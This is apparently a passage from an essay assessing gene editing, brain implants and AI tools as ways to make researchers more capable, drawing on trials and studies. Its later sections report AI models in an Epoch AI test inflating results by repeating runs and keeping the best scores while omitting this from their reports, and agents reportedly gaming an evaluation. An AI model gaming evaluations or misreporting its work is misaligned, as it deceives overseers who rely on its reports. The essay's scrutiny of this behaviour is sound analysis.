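Even perfectly delivered gene edits might come too late in adults, because some genes affect intelligence mainly by guiding the brain's early growth. One gene that is active in young, migrating neurons is about 80 times less active by age 27 than at its peak before birth, so editing it in an adult would probably do little.

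Denecke and Korpan note that other genes remain active throughout adulthood, including groups involved in connections between neurons and in the insulation around nerve fibres. About 84 per cent of all genes are active somewhere in the adult brain. But an active gene may not be able to rebuild what it helped to build in childhood. For example, it might help maintain a connection between neurons without changing which neurons are connected.

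Denecke and Korpan also argue that gene therapy has cured adults of diseases such as sickle cell anaemia. This is weak support for their plan. Doctors treat sickle cell anaemia by changing stem cells, which then make new blood, but the adult brain replaces few of its neurons.

The assumption that half of the effect survives is therefore a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. A sympathetic reviewer of Denecke and Korpan's proposal thinks that perhaps 1 to 20 per cent of adult cognition can still change. If only that share of each variant's effect survived, the 105-point gain would fall to between 2 and 42 points, even if every other part of the plan worked.

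In 2024, TsviBT's optimistic ceiling for gene editing in adults was a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. By 2026, TsviBT doubted that it could have large effects. *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reports that Denecke and Korpan switched from editing adults to editing reproductive cells. In *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), Lucas Harrington, the founder of Preventive, says that editing adults who are already ill is difficult and usually can't reverse the damage. Harrington has a commercial reason to prefer embryos, but Denecke and Korpan had good reason to keep working on adults if they thought it would succeed soon.

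### Brain implants

A brain–computer interface records signals from neurons, sends signals to them, or does both. Unlike the electrical stimulation discussed earlier, an implanted interface works from inside the skull, so it can target much smaller groups of cells. Implants have let paralysed people move a cursor, control a robotic arm and turn attempted speech into text.

These implants restore abilities that healthy people already have. A researcher who can use a keyboard would gain little from moving a cursor by thought, because typing speed rarely delays a discovery. There is no good evidence that an implant has improved reasoning in a healthy person.

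TsviBT thinks the most plausible way to make adults much more intelligent within ten years would be to add connections between distant parts of the brain. The long nerve fibres that carry signals between regions, along with their insulation, take up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. TsviBT suggests that so much wiring would not have evolved unless long-distance communication was important for thinking. But a larger brain may need more wiring just to keep working, in which case adding more might not help.

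Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and TsviBT guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. The number would have to double about every 18 months to grow from 10,000 to a million in ten years. Surgeons would also need a safer way to insert the electrodes, which currently kill more neurons than they record from.

Linking two people's brains with implants might require fewer connections, but it is unclear how much this would improve on conversation. A more basic problem for any such implant is that nobody knows which signals it should send. In 2026, TsviBT was still looking for someone to work out how an implant could greatly increase intelligence.

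### How long the trials would take

Denecke and Korpan planned to begin with cultured cells, then move to mice, cows and chimpanzees. Cows would be useful because scientists already have good polygenic scores for traits such as milk production, so they could check whether editing an adult cow changes the trait. The first human patients would have a brain disease such as Alzheimer's, and trials of intelligence enhancement would follow only if the treatment seemed safe.

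Denecke and Korpan hoped to finish the first stage in about a year. The other durations in this table are rough guesses.

| Stage | If everything goes well | With ordinary delays |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of accurate edits in cultured cells | 1 year | 3 years |
| Delivery and safety in mice | 1 year | 3 years |
| Larger animals | 2 years | 5 years |
| First trial in patients | 2 years | 4 years |
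| First trial in healthy volunteers | 2 years | 4 years |
| Total | 8 years | 19 years |

If work started now, the faster schedule would end in late 2034, leaving two years for regulators to approve the treatment and for researchers to benefit from it. That schedule allows no time for a failed stage. If each of the five stages had a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 17 per cent.

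The last stage could easily take longer than the table suggests. Someone with a fatal brain disease may reasonably accept a risk of cancer or brain damage, but a healthy researcher has much more to lose. Participants in the cholesterol trial will have 15 years of follow-up under US guidelines. Regulators can approve a treatment before the follow-up ends, but they would probably want years of data before letting healthy people make thousands of permanent changes to their brains. Regulators would be similarly cautious about an implant for healthy people, because it requires brain surgery.

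AI could shorten some of this work, for example by designing better editors or identifying which variants matter. But trials would still have to run long enough to detect slow-growing tumours, and the animal and human studies would still need funding. Denecke and Korpan estimated that the first year of laboratory work alone would cost about $795,000. The grant round that TsviBT helped to judge in 2026 planned to give $2–4 million to human enhancement projects of all kinds.

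Denecke and Korpan gave themselves a 10 per cent chance of having a treatment ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. When asked in 2026 whether biological enhancement could arrive in time to matter, TsviBT said that something faster than embryo methods would be welcome but that no such approach seemed likely to work.

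## Do AI tools make researchers more capable, or only do more of the work?

AI tools help people produce much more code, but people who let a tool do their thinking tend to learn less from the work. Unlike gene editing and brain implants, these tools are already widely used, and the best ones can do most of the engineering in an AI research project.

Whether a tool makes a researcher more capable depends partly on how well she works without it. Suppose a researcher completes four experiments a month alone and eight with an AI tool, then loses access to the tool after a year. If she now completes five a month alone, she has learned something from using it, and if she completes three, she has lost some of her skill. If the tool could complete seven a month with nobody directing it, it has mostly replaced her. Measuring only her output with the tool would not distinguish these cases. Losing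 some skill may not matter if she will always have the tool, unless she needs that skill to check its work.

### More code, but not many more products

The most detailed evidence on output comes from software companies, which is relevant because alignment experiments involve a lot of programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of a program. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

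AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. By April 2026 the remaining gain was 46 per cent. Using two stricter methods, they estimated that adopting AI raised output by an average of 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant. They think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but developers chose how much to use AI, and productive people may use it more.

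The extra pull requests do not seem to be padding. They were larger than before, the company did not undo a greater share of them, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI. That result is mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much since.

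Writing more code does not produce proportionally more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
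|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also found that developers published more new apps in most of the marketplaces they examined but, judging by downloads and ratings, people did not spend more time on new apps overall. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

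Demirer and colleagues think human steps, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release, hold back the final output. In their model, extra AI work is of little use without extra human work. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the work that only people do, and both start at 1. The power of −3 comes from their estimate of how poorly one kind of work substitutes for the other. If A rises to 2.8, output rises by 24 per cent. Even if A became unlimited, output would rise by only 26 per cent. People's own work would then matter more, because improving it by 10 per cent would raise output by 10 per cent, compared with about 4.5 per cent before AI.

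Research may have different bottlenecks from software, but the result was similar in the earlier example of a researcher who spends a quarter of the week coding. If coding took no time, that person's output would rise by only a third.

### What people learn when AI helps them

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a code library new to them. Half could use a chat assistant that would write the whole answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

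The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the AI group as scoring "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

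Participants took the quiz right after the task, so the trial does not show whether the difference lasted. The assistant used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A better model would probably have saved more time and might have left people with even less to work out themselves.

Not everyone who used AI learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

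| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
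| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as people without AI. The 12 who relied on it to do the work averaged 33 per cent. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who used it to understand the code may already have been better programmers. Grouping memory trainees by how much they improved causes the same problem.

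Trials that randomly assign people to different kinds of AI assistance avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school students, in which GPT-4 raised scores by 48 per cent on practice problems but lowered them by 17 per cent on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them, and most of the skills measured improved by about 0.98 standard deviations. The two results are consistent with coaching being better than giving answers, but they do not prove it, because the subjects and tests were very different.

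Students can also learn to use AI better. When Gallegos gave university students guidance on using a course assistant as a tutor, their final exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations. It is less clear that people should always struggle alone before using AI. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 students to study with or without an AI tutor. Those with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, and those who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first.

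*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports the most discouraging result. In this University of Maryland trial, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors to offer their students an AI tutor or to teach as usual. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had the tutor.

However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever used the tutor. If it harmed only its users, their scores would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a median student into the bottom 1 per cent. That is not believable for a tool many of them opened once. Offering an official tutor may have encouraged students to use other AI tools,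 or the instructors in the two groups may have taught or graded differently. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it, so the trial is weak evidence about AI tutoring.

Other trials are more favourable. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59) on tests meant to prevent AI use. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, gained about as much from AI as from human tutors. A researcher who needs to learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics can therefore get some of the benefits of a personal tutor from AI at any hour.

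These students were learning material that teachers already understood, and experienced researchers may respond differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on a site for competitive programming. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among people who had taken part in elite contests. Elite programmers may use AI more wisely, or the exception may arise because qualifying for those contests requires skill without AI, so people whose skills had suffered may never have qualified.

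### Can AI agents do the research themselves?

An AI system that could turn a question into a good paper would replace much of what researchers do now. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, a subject close to alignment. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

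They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had read the literature, repaired crashing computers and run hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

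These were mostly failures of research taste, not technical skill. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the work. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that had a clear numerical target. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

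Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good scores. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeats and Sol's did not mention them, so a person had to read the records to discover them. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, apparently because it reproduced the published method from its training data.

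This test covered one discovery, and models released since then may do better. They still seem to fall short on everyday research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Mathematics and alignment

AI has done much better in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s.

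These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only do routine work. They probably differ from those of Kirgis and colleagues because mathematicians had already chosen the problems and defined what would count as a solution. A proof also contains everything needed to check it. The agents in the Kirgis study had to decide which experiments would answer the question and whether the answer was good enough.

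Some alignment problems can be turned into a score. One example is weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, much as people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure how much of the stronger model's ability survives the poor supervision:

share recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)

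Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 79.4 per cent after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 19.4 of the 20 percentage points between them, so the share recovered is 0.97.

The website Tokenfeed reports that a team of Claude agents scored 0.97 in an experiment at Anthropic, and Kirgis and colleagues list a project of this kind in which agents did better than a limited human comparison. But Tokenfeed also reports that the method did not work well outside the original setting and that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Its account is second-hand, though it fits the pattern in Epoch AI's test. Agents can search quickly for a higher score, but people then have to check whether that score reflects a real improvement.

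### The case that AI already does most of the research

AI companies' own accounts are more impressive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI already automates a major component of AI research and speeds up everyone who works on it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make fewer than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its work. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

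These claims do not necessarily conflict with the failed papers. Companies have many well-defined engineering tasks, and improving a known measure may contribute more to AI progress than writing original papers. A count of decisions can also mislead, because a person who makes only five in a hundred may still be choosing which project to pursue. But the companies benefit from appearing close to automated research, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention its work on the smaller model. METR (2026) judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

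### Which human skills become more valuable?

If AI does most of the coding and runs most of the experiments, finding mistakes becomes a larger part of a researcher's job. This has already happened to reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

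A similar change is under way in open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people continued to review about 80 per cent of code changes that showed no sign of AI. For changes from "fleet operators", contributors who appear to run many AI agents at once, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to less than 30 per cent.

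Less human checking has not caused obvious damage at the company, where the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. That is only partly reassuring for research. People often notice a faulty program because it crashes or annoys a customer, but a faulty test of a model's honesty may produce a believable number, and nobody will look for the fault unless someone suspects the number is wrong.

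In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who used AI were weakest at finding errors. This suggests that a new researcher who leaves the coding to AI may finish more projects but be less able to tell which results are wrong. They could reduce the risk by explaining the code back to the assistant, predicting what each part will do, or regularly debugging a small experiment without help. The trial didn't assign anyone to these habits, so their benefit is a reasonable guess.

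Choosing questions well also becomes more valuable when answers are easier to get. AI tools could help researchers get better at it by giving them feedback sooner. In the earlier example, a record of 20 predictions was enough to show that a researcher was overconfident. A researcher who runs 20 experiments a year would need a year to find that out, but one whose AI tools run 20 a month could find out in a month. This would work only if researchers made the predictions themselves and examined the results, and it would help little with choices that take years to prove right or wrong.

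### Will these skills still be scarce in ten years?

It would be risky to assume that people will still have an advantage in judgement by 2036. Import AI reports METR's estimates of the longest tasks that leading models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The estimates rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling every four or five months. At that pace, they would reach a working year in about three more years.

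The projection may be wrong in either direction. The tasks have clear results, unlike much research, and METR says its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are not a robust measurement. But METR has not seen progress slow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

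AI may be better placed than people to learn research taste, for which feedback is slow or unreliable. Few physicists write enough papers in a lifetime to learn reliably which kinds attract more citations, but an AI system could learn from the records of thousands of projects. This weakens the argument that taste will stay scarce because AI systems learn best from quick, reliable feedback. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that if an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, it could be used to train better research agents. Their AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts but listed them beside trivial ones. Both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

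Alignment researchers have another reason to stay able to check results themselves. If they ask one AI system whether another is safe, they need grounds for trusting the first. The models in Epoch AI's test left out facts that would have made their work look worse, and people discovered this by reading the records themselves. Even if AI became better than people at checking most research, someone would still need to understand enough to decide when to believe it.
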